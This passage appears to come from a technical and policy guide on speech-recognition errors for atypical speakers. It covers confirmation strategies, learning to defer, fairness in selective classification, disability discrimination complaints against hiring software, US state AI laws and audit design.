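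Asking a different question is more likely to work than asking the user to repeat the date. The fifth and the fifteenth of a month always fall on different weekdays, so the clinic can ask "Which day of the week is that?" and get an answer the recognizer may handle better. The clinic could reasonably ask for one repeat, then ask one question of this kind, and then send the user elsewhere.

### Confirming a doubtful result

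A confirmation helps correct an error only if the caller notices the error. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tested whether slower playback helps people notice errors. They had 48 people read phrases of five to ten words aloud. Google's recognizer transcribed each phrase, a synthetic voice read the transcript back once, and the participant judged whether it was right. When the recognizer's confidence fell below 0.93, some versions of the system slowed the playback or beeped before it.

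| Playback | Correct judgments | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at normal speed (200 words per minute) | 80% | 4.52 seconds |
| Everything slowed to 140 words per minute | 76% | 5.43 seconds |
| Only low-confidence results slowed | 85% | 4.85 seconds |
| A beep before low-confidence results | 79% | 5.42 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful results gave 85% accuracy, compared with 76% when every result was slowed, a relative gain of 12%. Accuracy at normal playback speed was 80%, which was not significantly different from 85%. Each participant heard only ten phrases in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The study also slowed whole phrases, so it doesn't show whether slowing a single uncertain word would work better.

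The participants also found only 49% of the errors across all conditions, including 62% of the missing words but just 2% of the added ones. The clinic should therefore ask about the date by itself ("The fifteenth, is that right?") instead of reading the whole request back.

Missed errors also mean that a confirmation is worth the time only when an error is more likely. The earlier break-even point, a 2.5% chance of error, assumed that callers catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the break-even point doubles to 5%.

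Only 22% of the sighted native English speakers Nowrin and Vertanen tested agreed that computers had difficulty understanding their speech. For a caller with dysarthria, the recognizer also has to recognize the answer correctly, and Alsayegh and Masood's error rates exclude words as short as "yes" and "no". Answering by pressing 1 or 2 avoids that problem. Slower playback would not help with a wrong date that has a confidence of 0.97 either. A text message after every booking would give the caller a chance to catch that error without lengthening the call.

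### Changing the channel or the model

Typing bypasses the speech recognizer, so it avoids all mishearings, including those made with high confidence. But cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS often affect the hands as well as the voice, and a second-language speaker may find writing harder than talking. The clinic can offer everyone a keypad or text messages at the start of the call, but it shouldn't assume that people whose speech it can't recognize are able to type.

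Switching to a larger model requires no effort from the user, but the gain depends on whether that model fails on different inputs. In Burleigh's grading cascade, the larger model agreed only moderately with the experts on the cases it received. Mansoor and colleagues found large differences between systems on one speaker's whispering, so a speech recognizer from another company may be a better choice than a larger one from the same family.

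Models trained on disordered speech do better on new speakers, as Moure and colleagues' halved error rate suggests. The 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge supplied recordings of people with speech disabilities for training, and the winning team reached a word error rate of 8.11%. A personalized model is trained on the user's own voice. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes such models for 432 people, each of whom had recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6%, compared with 31% for a recognizer not trained on the individual, and the most severely affected speakers gained the most.

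The results cover short phrases from people who were able and willing to record 300 of them, so performance may be worse in a telephone conversation. A patient who calls the clinic three times a year will never supply that much speech through calls alone. The maker of the patient's phone or communication device is better placed to train a personal model, and the clinic could then accept text from that device. For someone with a progressive condition such as ALS, the model would also need occasional new recordings.

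### Correcting the transcript

A language model can sometimes use context to correct errors in a transcript. For example, it may correct "how many rafelles" to "how many refills" without the audio. But it may also change words that were right.

Hernandez and colleagues measured both effects. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 130,000 pairs of recognizer output and correct text, from 369 people with Parkinson's disease. In one version, they wrote the recognizer's confidence next to each word and told the model that low-confidence words were more likely to be wrong. They compared this with correcting every transcript without using confidence scores, and with correcting only transcripts that contained a low-confidence word. The table shows word error rates for one recognizer, Parakeet.

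| Speech | Uncorrected | Correct everything | Correct only if a word is doubtful | Show the model the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, sentences shared between speakers | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Parkinson's, individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| Dysarthria from the TORGO collection | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

The abstract reports a 47% reduction in errors on TORGO. This is the reduction from confidence-guided correction relative to blind correction, which had nearly doubled the error rate. Relative to the uncorrected transcripts, confidence-guided correction reduced errors by 2.3%, or a quarter of a percentage point.

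The gain on shared sentences was probably large because many speakers had read the same material, so the language model could learn the sentences during training and restore them from partial matches. Most of the gain disappeared when people said something of their own. A clinic's calls are somewhat repetitive, so its results might fall between these two, but the clinic most needs to get dates and names right, and those vary from call to call.

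Even guided correction made some transcripts worse. Among the individual commands and spontaneous utterances, it improved 24.3% of those with below-average confidence and worsened 12.0%. Of those with above-average confidence, it improved 10.1% and worsened 5.0%. On TORGO, it improved 9.6% of the low-confidence utterances and worsened 5.1%. Outside the shared sentences, an operator who adopted it would therefore get roughly one worse transcript for every two improved ones.

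The examples suggest that blind correction can replace a correct word with one that is more common in the training data. The recognizer correctly returned "teased" with a confidence of 0.99, but blind correction changed it to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data, and forms of "tease" 7 times. The guided model kept "teased". It also changed "trained" to the correct "trading", even though the recognizer's confidence in "trained" was 0.96, so it could use context to fix an error that a confidence threshold would miss.

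Settings that reduced errors for one group of speakers increased them for another. Of the 12 ways tested to calculate the confidence scores, the one that worked best on Whisper's transcripts of the shared sentences cut the error rate there from 13.10% to 4.19% but raised it on TORGO from 8.64% to 15.40%. Only one of the 12 improved Whisper's TORGO transcripts, and by just 0.13 percentage points. An operator should choose the settings using recordings from the people who will use the service, then measure the result on recordings not used to choose them.

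Correction can also make errors harder to notice, which word error rates don't measure. "Rafelles" is visibly wrong, and a receptionist or a plausibility check can catch it. If the language model replaces it with the wrong medicine, the transcript reads smoothly and the error is easy to miss. "The fifth" and "the fifteenth" are equally plausible dates, so context is often not enough to choose between them. The clinic should keep the original transcript and its confidence scores, and ask the caller to confirm any date or name that the correction has changed.

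### Learning to defer

A transfer to the receptionist helps only if the receptionist is likely to do better. The clinic's threshold of 0.2 under Chow's rule is correct only if the receptionist never makes a mistake. If the receptionist gets 5% of bookings wrong, a transfer takes 4 + 20 × 0.05 = 5 minutes on average, and the threshold rises to 5/20, or 0.25.

The receptionist's error rate depends on the caller too. For a particular case x, the rule becomes

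e(x) > c/L + h(x)

where e(x) is the software's chance of error, c is the cost of a transfer, L is the cost of an error and h(x) is the chance that the person gets this case wrong. If the receptionist would misunderstand a caller with severe dysarthria 30% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed training a model to make this comparison, in *Predict Responsibly*, and called the approach learning to defer. Their training objective adds up the losses of the model and the person together:

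Σ<sub>i</sub> [(1 − s<sub>i</sub>) · loss of the model on case i + s<sub>i</sub> · (loss of the person on case i + γ)]

Here s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the system passes case i to the person and 0 if it keeps it, and γ is the penalty for passing it on. If the person is equally good at every case, passing cases on is the same as withholding doubtful outputs. If the person is better at some cases than others, the model can pass on those cases and specialize in the rest. In tests with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased, Madras and colleagues found that passing cases on could make the combined system more accurate and less biased.

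Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the choice into ordinary classification. They give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. On a training case with the correct answer y, the loss is

−log p<sub>y</sub>(x) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] · log p<sub>defer</sub>(x)

The model's loss is therefore lower when it gives "defer" a high score on cases the person got right. Suppose the answer is "fifth" with a probability of 0.6 and "fifteenth" with 0.4, and the receptionist is right 95% of the time on such calls. The average loss is lowest when the outputs are these three probabilities divided by their sum, 1.95. That gives 0.31 for "fifth", 0.21 for "fifteenth" and 0.49 for "defer", so the software transfers the call. If the receptionist were right only half the time, the outputs would be 0.40,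 0.27 and 0.33, and the software would keep the call. This version has no penalty for transferring a call, but an operator can add one.

The clinic has more than two paths and can compare them all in the same way. In the next table, the software estimates a 30% chance of a wrong booking for each of two callers, a typical speaker on a bad line and a speaker with dysarthria. Each cell is the number of minutes the path takes plus 20 times the chance that the booking is still wrong afterwards. The inputs are illustrative.

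| Path | Typical caller on a bad line | Caller with dysarthria |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 0 + 20 × 0.30 = 6.0 | 0 + 20 × 0.30 = 6.0 |
| Ask for the date again | 0.25 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.25 | 0.25 + 20 × 0.30 = 6.25 |
| Enter the date on a keypad | 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4 | 2 + 20 × 0.02 = 2.4 |
| Transfer to the receptionist | 4 + 20 × 0.05 = 5.0 | 4 + 20 × 0.15 = 7.0 |

The software's confidence is equally low for both callers, but the best option is the keypad for the caller with dysarthria and a repeat for the other. With these figures, the receptionist is the worst option for the caller with dysarthria, because the call takes longer and three in 20 bookings still go wrong. If this caller can't use a keypad, the clinic needs a better option than any in the table, such as a listener who knows the caller's speech.

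Data for learning to defer are hard to get because they must include cases that both the software and the person have answered, with a correct answer known from another source. Most receptionists have handled few callers with severe dysarthria, so their error rate for that group will be uncertain, and a model trained mainly on typical callers may wrongly predict that the receptionist will understand everyone.

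### When people make the same mistakes

Human listeners can also struggle with speech that the recognizer gets wrong. For half of the speakers in Green and colleagues' study, the personalized models beat expert human transcribers by at least 9 percentage points. Unlike those transcribers, a receptionist can ask questions and check the calendar, but one who doesn't know the user's speech isn't necessarily a reliable fallback.

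Human raters may also share a model's biases. The language models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested gave lower grades to hedged interview answers, and an interviewer might well do the same. If so, sending the applicant to a person replaces one biased score with another that carries more authority.

Learning to defer can't correct for this if the operator uses human grades as the correct answers, because the raters will then appear perfect, even on the applicants they mark down unfairly. Bookings are easier to check, because the caller can say which date was right. For interviews, an employer could test the raters by having them grade plain and hedged versions of the same answers.

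### A request for captions before an interview

Detectors examine what the user says or writes, so they can miss cases where the user can't follow the system. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview company HireVue that alleges such a case, among other things. It filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

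According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. is a Deaf and Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019. She speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. In June 2024, Intuit invited her to an automated HireVue video interview for a promotion. She asked for human captioning so she could follow the spoken instructions and questions. Intuit allegedly replied that the software had subtitles she could turn on. The complaint alleges that no such option existed when she began, and that she had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes.

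Intuit rejected her application in August. The following month, she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". The complaint argues that HireVue's speech recognition was unlikely to transcribe her accurately and that software scoring her from bad transcripts was likely to mark her down.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint is based on a mistaken assumption and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

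If HireVue is right, automated scoring did not lower D.K.'s chances. The allegation about captions doesn't depend on that dispute, because an applicant who can't follow a question is at a disadvantage however the employer scores the answer. Confidence scores for her answers would not have revealed the missing captions.

The complaint also describes why people may not ask for help. The invitation gave an address for technical support but didn't mention accommodations, and D.K. knew whom to contact only because she already worked there. She was afraid that asking Intuit to waive the interview could hurt her chances. A request form therefore has to appear before the test starts, and the people who decide on the application shouldn't see who used it.

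An earlier episode in the complaint shows how choosing a user's path for them can do harm. Software that checked whether D.K. followed her telephone scripts allegedly misrecognized her speech and reported that she had deviated from them. Intuit then moved her from phone calls to text chat, though customers had rated her calls well. The move would have stopped the faulty measurements, but it also took away a part of her job that she was doing well. Having a person check a sample of her calls would have fixed the measurement problem without changing her work.

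The case has no reported outcome. Public Justice, one of the organizations representing D.K., lists none on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, Bussing expects a settlement and notes that the public can see little of the process because an administrative agency is handling it.

A change in EEOC policy complicates the federal option. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the agency had told staff in an internal memo to close charges by the end of September 2025 if they were based solely on unintentional discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, confirms that the agency closed such charges and issued letters allowing the workers to sue. D.K.'s complaint also alleges a denied accommodation, so it is not based solely on unintentional discrimination.

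### A test that measures the wrong thing

Another complaint concerns a test that could work as designed and still exclude people unfairly. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) announced a complaint to California's Civil Rights Department about Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

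The complaint alleges that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and so may screen out qualified applicants with those conditions. It argues that using such a test before a conditional job offer could be an unlawful medical examination. The department has been asked to investigate these allegations, and the announcement includes no reply from Criteria.

If the allegations are right, no confidence score would reveal the problem. The software can record and score every answer correctly, and an autistic applicant's low score would accurately measure how well they match faces to words. The mistake would be using that score to judge whether they can do the job. Person-fit statistics could also fail to flag the applicant, because their answers might look typical of a low scorer.

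Most of the options in this section would also fail. Retaking the test would probably give a similar score, and a human marker would have to apply the same key. The fix is to drop the test or offer another that measures the work itself, such as a sample of the job's tasks. To find this kind of failure, an employer has to compare scores with later job performance, or ask before buying the test why the job requires the ability it measures.

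### What the law requires

The Americans with Disabilities Act, the oldest of the relevant US laws, goes furthest in requiring alternatives. Employers must provide reasonable accommodations during the application process, which can include captions or a different form of test. The law also bars tests that screen out disabled people without a job-related reason, and prohibits questions about disability before a conditional job offer. It separately requires clinics to communicate effectively with people who have hearing, vision or speech disabilities. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination in 2025, but as HR Dive points out, the laws themselves still apply, and an employer can be liable for a tool another company built.

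Newer state laws mostly require notice. The Illinois and Connecticut dates in the table below come from *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Colorado's law also grants a right to human review. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect.

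| Law | In force from | What it offers the user |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Already in force | Reasonable accommodation, including before a decision |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | 1 January 2026 | Notice that an employer is using AI in decisions such as hiring |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice beforehand, and human review on request after an unfavorable decision |
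| Connecticut Senate Bill 5, rules on notice to applicants | 1 October 2027 | Notice that the applicant is dealing with automated technology |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the reviewer to have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained for the task, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. For a spoken interview, that should mean listening to the recording instead of reading the recognizer's transcript. Notices must also be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English.

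The right has several gaps. The user has to ask for the review, and the company has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The separate right to correct inaccurate personal data doesn't cover scores or predictions. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. It also exempts routine scheduling and customer service triage unless they materially affect access to a service such as health care. The law probably wouldn't cover the clinic's wrong booking, but it might cover software that decided how soon a patient could see a doctor.

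Timing matters most for someone in D.K.'s position. Colorado's review comes after the rejection, when the recording may already contain answers to questions the applicant couldn't follow. A reviewer can correct a bad transcript of a good answer, but only an accommodation arranged before the interview, such as captions, could help the applicant follow the questions.

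## Checking which users the system misses and which it turns away

Withholding doubtful outputs usually raises a service's average accuracy, but it can also make the service more unequal. Suppose a recognizer produces 900 outputs for typical users and 100 for atypical users, and the operator withholds the outputs with the lowest confidence.

| | Typical users | Atypical users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
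| Right before withholding | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Right among the outputs used | 776 of 800 (97%) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 807 of 850 (95%) |
| Errors that get through | 24 of 90 | 19 of 40 | 43 of 130 |
| Right outputs withheld | 34 of 810 | 29 of 60 | 63 of 870 |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to about 95%, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 35. The operator withholds 53% of the wrong outputs for atypical users, so nearly half still get through, compared with about a quarter for typical users. It also needlessly withholds 48% of atypical users' correct outputs, compared with only 4% of typical users'. For atypical users, the confidence score therefore hardly separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

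### How a stricter threshold can widen the gap

Concern about this effect goes back mainly to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading clue often appears with the right answer, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy in each group.

| Data | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy in the worst-served group as the threshold rose |
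|---|---|---|---|
| 202,599 celebrity photos | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| 11,788 bird photos | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rose and fell |
| 156,848 chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung or not | A support device, such as a chest tube | Rose and fell |
| 448,000 online comments | Toxic or not | A mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| 412,349 sentence pairs | How one sentence bears on the other | Negation words | Rose slowly |

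Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model reading X-rays can learn to use the tube as a clue. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed yet. On the sentence pairs, withholding half of all outputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77% to 95% in the next lowest.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is an output's confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at 0 for a coin toss. A threshold τ removes every output with a margin M between −τ and τ, so the accuracy of the rest is

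A(τ) = P(M ≥ τ) / [P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and only the center of the curve differs between groups. Each cell gives the share of used outputs that are right, then the share of outputs that are used.

| Threshold τ (as a stated probability) | Group starting at 90% | Group starting at 60% | Group starting at 40% |
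|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | 90% right, 100% used | 60% right, 100% used | 40% right, 100% used |
| 0.5 (73%) | 95% right, 82% used | 64% right, 63% used | 36% right, 63% used |
| 1 (88%) | 98% right, 62% used | 68% right, 33% used | 32% right, 33% used |
| 2.4 (99%) | 99.9% right, 13% used | 80% right, 2% used | 20% right, 2% used |

In the group that starts at 90% accuracy, most errors have low confidence, so raising the threshold removes them early. In the group that starts at 60%, wrong outputs are nearly as confident as right ones, so the threshold removes both. In the group that starts at 40%, the most confident outputs are the most likely to be wrong.

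Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy if at least half of the outputs were right to begin with, and otherwise decreases it. The result fits the celebrity photos, where fewer than half of the outputs for the worst-served group were right. It doesn't cover the bird photos and X-rays, where more than half of that group's outputs were right to begin with but there was a long tail of confident errors.

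Even when withholding outputs helps every group, it may help the worst-served group less than withholding them without regard to group would. To test this, Jones and colleagues kept the number of right and wrong outputs the same but spread them across groups at random. In the opening example, 81% of the outputs used for atypical users would then be right, instead of 62%. Real confidence scores did substantially worse than this comparison for the worst-served groups.

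For groups that start above half, a confidence score can match the comparison at every threshold only if

f<sub>others</sub>(0) / f<sub>worst</sub>(0) ≤ (1 − A<sub>others</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>worst</sub>)

where f(0) is the density of outputs on the borderline between right and wrong, and A is accuracy before withholding. With error rates of 10% and 40%, the worst-served group needs at least four times the density of borderline outputs. The bell curves above give it only 2.2 times, so they fail the test.

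Making the groups' accuracy more equal before withholding makes the condition easier to meet. Jones and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimize the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest. Accuracy in the worst-served group then rose consistently as the threshold increased. Group DRO also made the groups' margins more alike, which matters because equal accuracy isn't quite enough in theory. If two groups both start at 90% but one group's margins are twice as spread out, a threshold of 1 raises its accuracy to 95% and the other's to 98%.

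These experiments show that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. Jones and colleagues used no speech data. They chose data with known misleading clues, and they strengthened the clue in the X-rays by selecting training images so that device and diagnosis matched 90% of the time.

### Later evidence

The effect also occurs with numerical predictions, such as essay scores or costs. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, predicted patients' annual medical expenses and withheld the most uncertain predictions. Errors in the remaining predictions shrank for women, who were the majority, and grew for men.

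They reproduced this in a simulation where a high value of one feature meant less predictable outcomes for 90% of people and more predictable outcomes for the other 10%. An uncertainty measure fitted to everyone reflected the majority's pattern, so it tended to keep the worst predictions for the minority. Leaving that feature out of the uncertainty measure let both groups improve, with slightly more error overall. A clinic could have the same problem with any speech signal that has opposite meanings for typical callers and callers with dysarthria.

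A valid guarantee on the overall error rate still allows a higher rate for some cases. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, with a 5% limit on its error rate. The overall rate met the limit in all three repeats of the test. But among alarms without a usable pulse signal, which made up 6% of the total, the error rate was 7.5% (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% for the rest. The repeats reused some of the same alarms, so these counts are less certain than they look.

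*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested prediction ranges for the progress of Alzheimer's disease. A standard method met its coverage target overall but fell short for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. Calibrating each subgroup separately didn't always help. With a 95% target, one such method covered only 58% of people with two copies of a particular gene variant.

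### What the remedies need to know about the user

Several remedies use people's groups only during training, so the operator doesn't have to ask live users about themselves. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, train a model so that

P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = a) = P(Y = 1 | Φ(x), D = b)

where Y is the right answer, Φ(x) is the model's internal features for the input, and a and b are groups. Once the features are known, the group should carry no further information about the answer. For the clinic, two recordings with the same features would have to be equally likely to mean "the fifteenth", whoever the caller was. Lee and colleagues prove that scores calibrated within every group, which such features make possible, let every group's accuracy rise with the threshold.

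They compared the share of positive predictions that were correct in each group and measured the gap across all thresholds. On census data, the gap was 0.220 with ordinary training, 0.116 with group DRO and 0.021 with their method. Average accuracy over the thresholds fell from 0.931 with ordinary training to 0.911 with group DRO and 0.887 with their method. They had created much of the imbalance in this data by removing all but 50 high earners of one sex. On chest X-rays, group DRO widened the gap from 0.064 to 0.080, while their method narrowed it to 0.031 with no loss of accuracy.

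Other remedies set a separate threshold for each group, so the system must know the user's group when it decides. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the operator choose a coverage for each group and then minimize errors while giving every group the same share of positive decisions. Setting these thresholds requires examples from each group, but they can be unlabeled. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) instead controls the error rate among the decisions made in each group.

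| Remedy | Needed beforehand | Needed for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Labeled examples with group membership | Nothing |
| Lee and colleagues' training method | Labeled examples with group membership | Nothing |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues' atypicality correction | Labeled examples, without groups | How unusual the input is |
| A set coverage for each group | Unlabeled examples from each group | Group membership |
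| A set error rate for each group | Labeled examples from each group | Group membership |

A clinic could ask callers about their speech, but many would reasonably refuse to answer, and a US employer can't ask about disability before a job offer. The atypicality correction doesn't require asking, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it across groups using skin photographs, not speech.

### Why coverage, risk and delay can't all be equal

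An operator that wants to treat groups equally has to decide whether to equalize their coverage, their selective risk or their average delay.

In the opening example, typical users have a coverage of 89% and a selective risk of 3%. No detector could achieve both for atypical users, because only 60 of their 100 outputs are right. With a perfect detector, the operator could use those 60 and only one wrong output without the risk passing 3%. In general, a group with accuracy A can't have a coverage above A/(1 − r) at a selective risk of r. Here that limit is 0.60/0.97, or 62%. If the operator instead matched the 89% coverage by withholding 11 outputs, 29 of the 89 it used (33%) would be wrong even if all 11 withheld outputs were wrong.

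Holding every output to the same standard doesn't produce equal risk either. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that a single threshold generally leaves groups with different error rates among their decisions, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated in each group. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the dates have a confidence of 0.98 for typical callers and 0.85 for atypical callers. The software uses all the dates, and 2% of typical callers' bookings and 15% of atypical callers' bookings are wrong.

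*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that withholding some decisions can equalize four measures of error between groups, even if the right answer is "yes" more often in one group. But those measures cover only the cases the system decides, and it may withhold far more decisions in one group than in another.

Delay depends on the alternative as well as the threshold. If every transfer takes 4 minutes, withholding 11% of typical users' outputs delays them by an average of 0.4 minutes per request, and withholding 50% of atypical users' outputs delays them by an average of 2 minutes. The clinic could equalize these delays without using more wrong outputs by giving atypical users an alternative that takes about 53 seconds, such as a keypad for those who can use one.

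For a booking line, limiting selective risk should usually come first, because a wrong booking does more harm than a short wait. Unequal coverage isn't necessarily unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicted students' answers withheld 15 to 18% of predictions for younger year groups and 22 to 29% for older ones. The paper doesn't treat this as unfair, because the system withheld more predictions where answers were harder to predict. Coverage matters more when withholding an output leaves the person with nothing, as when a test answer receives no score.

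### The harms of being flagged

Referring a user to a human reviewer can itself disadvantage them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that hides a model's uncertain predictions and leaves those cases to a loan officer alone. Applicants from groups with less training data would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which officer they got, so two equally creditworthy people could go through different processes. The paper also cites evidence that most lenders' overrides of a model are no better than random or favor people who are already advantaged.

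Sargeant and colleagues argue that this rule could be unlawful indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Although neutral on its face, the rule can put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that it was a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Less discriminatory alternatives include recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and showing the officer the prediction with a warning. Their argument is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases, not a court ruling, and they leave open whether warnings improve decisions.

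The clinic could apply the last idea by showing the receptionist the software's two candidate dates, marked as doubtful. The caller might then have less to repeat, though the receptionist might trust these guesses too readily.

| Harm | How it arises | Possible reply | What the reply leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The alternative is slower | Offer it to everyone from the start, so that people can skip the failed attempts | Too many people may choose it |
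| Loss of privacy | The operator stores speech measurements or replays calls | Delete the flag when the call ends | The next call starts from zero |
| A disability on record | A history of failures looks like a diagnosis | Store only the person's chosen setting, such as "keypad first" | Staff may guess the reason |
| Suspicion of cheating | Misscored answers form an unusual pattern | Recheck the scoring before questioning the person | Examiners need time to do it |
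| A worse service | The alternative is less accurate or offers less | Let the person decline it | The person may not know that the software is failing |

The record may also be false. The sequential test can flag a caller who has only a 35% chance of being badly served, so a stored note that such a caller has a speech impairment would probably be wrong more often than not.

Accusations of cheating can be even less reliable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 test takers cheat, and a person-fit statistic flags half of the cheats and 5% of the honest people. It flags 50 cheats and 495 honest people, so only about 9% of those flagged have cheated. If the scoring software misreads some honest people's answers, even more of the flags will be false.

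Offering the alternative to every caller avoids singling anyone out, and it should be the default wherever the receptionist has time. But it can't replace detection, because someone who doesn't know their booking is wrong has no reason to ask for help. Because calls are short, a clinic that deletes every flag between them will keep failing the same people. A reasonable compromise is to ask after a difficult call whether the person would like to start with the keypad next time, and to store only the answer.

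Letting people decline the move matters most when it would take something away from them, as happened, according to D.K.'s complaint, when Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat. If a caller prefers to stay with the software, it can confirm every booking instead of only the doubtful ones.

### An audit procedure

An audit has to find the errors that get through and the people sent elsewhere needlessly. The clinic could run one as follows.

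1. Draw a random sample of all requests without looking at confidence, as Texas does in its state tests. Include requests the software passed on, and save the answer it would have given.
2. Get the right answer from the caller, or from someone who listens to the recording without seeing the transcript.
3. Sort each request into one of four outcomes: used and right, used and wrong, withheld and right, or withheld and wrong.
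4. Count the outcomes for each user, then report them by group with intervals.
5. Find out whether the people sent elsewhere were served better there.
6. Repeat the audit after every change of model, since Metzger and colleagues found that a new recognizer can be much worse for one accent.

The sample has to be chosen without regard to confidence because ordinary records show the right answer for only some requests. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that get outcome data only for the people they accept, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A policy can look equal among accepted people but not be equal across everyone. The clinic's records have the opposite gap. The receptionist usually finds out the right date for transferred callers, while a wrong booking completed by the software may go unnoticed until the patient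 misses an appointment.

Operators should check the reference answer before blaming the model for a confident error, because the reference answer may be wrong. When accuracy in two groups of sentence pairs seemed to fall at very high confidence thresholds, Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident cases and found that 17 were mislabeled.

Counting by user matters because, as *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* notes, a model that is fair across groups may still be unfair to individual speakers. Group results also need confidence intervals. In the opening example, 19 wrong outputs out of 50 give a 95% interval of about 25% to 53%, compared with 2% to 4% for typical users. Both intervals assume that outputs are independent, so they should be wider if a few people supplied most of the outputs.

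A gap between two groups may come from some other difference between them. In a collection of smart-speaker commands that Herron and colleagues analyzed, the error rate for men appeared to be about twice the rate for women. They no longer found a consistent difference when they compared men and women matched on age, ethnicity, first language and economic background. Error rates for Black speakers were still higher than average after the same kind of matching. An audit that reported only the difference between men and women would have directed attention to the wrong people.

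The clinic can use the follow-up in step 5 to compare the alternative with the answers the software would have given. The software would have been wrong on 66 of the 100 typical requests it withheld and 21 of the 50 atypical ones. Suppose the receptionist gets 5 of the typical requests and 8 of the atypical ones wrong. Using the earlier figures of 4 minutes for a transfer and 20 for a wrong booking, each transfer saves an average of 8.2 minutes for typical users but only 1.2 minutes for atypical users. If the receptionist got 12 of the 50 atypical requests wrong, those transfers would take more time than they saved, and the clinic should look for a better alternative.

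### Why a random audit misses rare users

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates the chance that an audit passes a system that fails in 15% of cases from a small group and 2% of all other cases. The small group makes up 1% of cases. The auditor sets a 5% limit on the failure rate, checks 400 random cases, and passes the system if at most 11 have failed. The system has an 85% chance of passing, even though its failure rate for the small group is three times the limit.

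A sample of 400 contains about four cases from that group, with an average of 0.6 failures among them. The sample has a 55% chance of containing no failures from the group. A larger audit of the same kind doesn't help, because the overall failure rate is only 2.1%. With 1,600 cases, the system passes almost every time.

To judge the group itself, the auditor needs enough cases from it. If none of the checked cases turns out to be wrong, the number required is

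n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

where ε is the error rate to rule out and δ is the accepted chance of being mistaken. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses this formula to show that 29 clean checks rule out an error rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Testing ten groups at once takes 51 each, because there are more chances to be wrong. For a group that makes up 1% of calls, 29 checks mean a random sample of about 2,900 calls.

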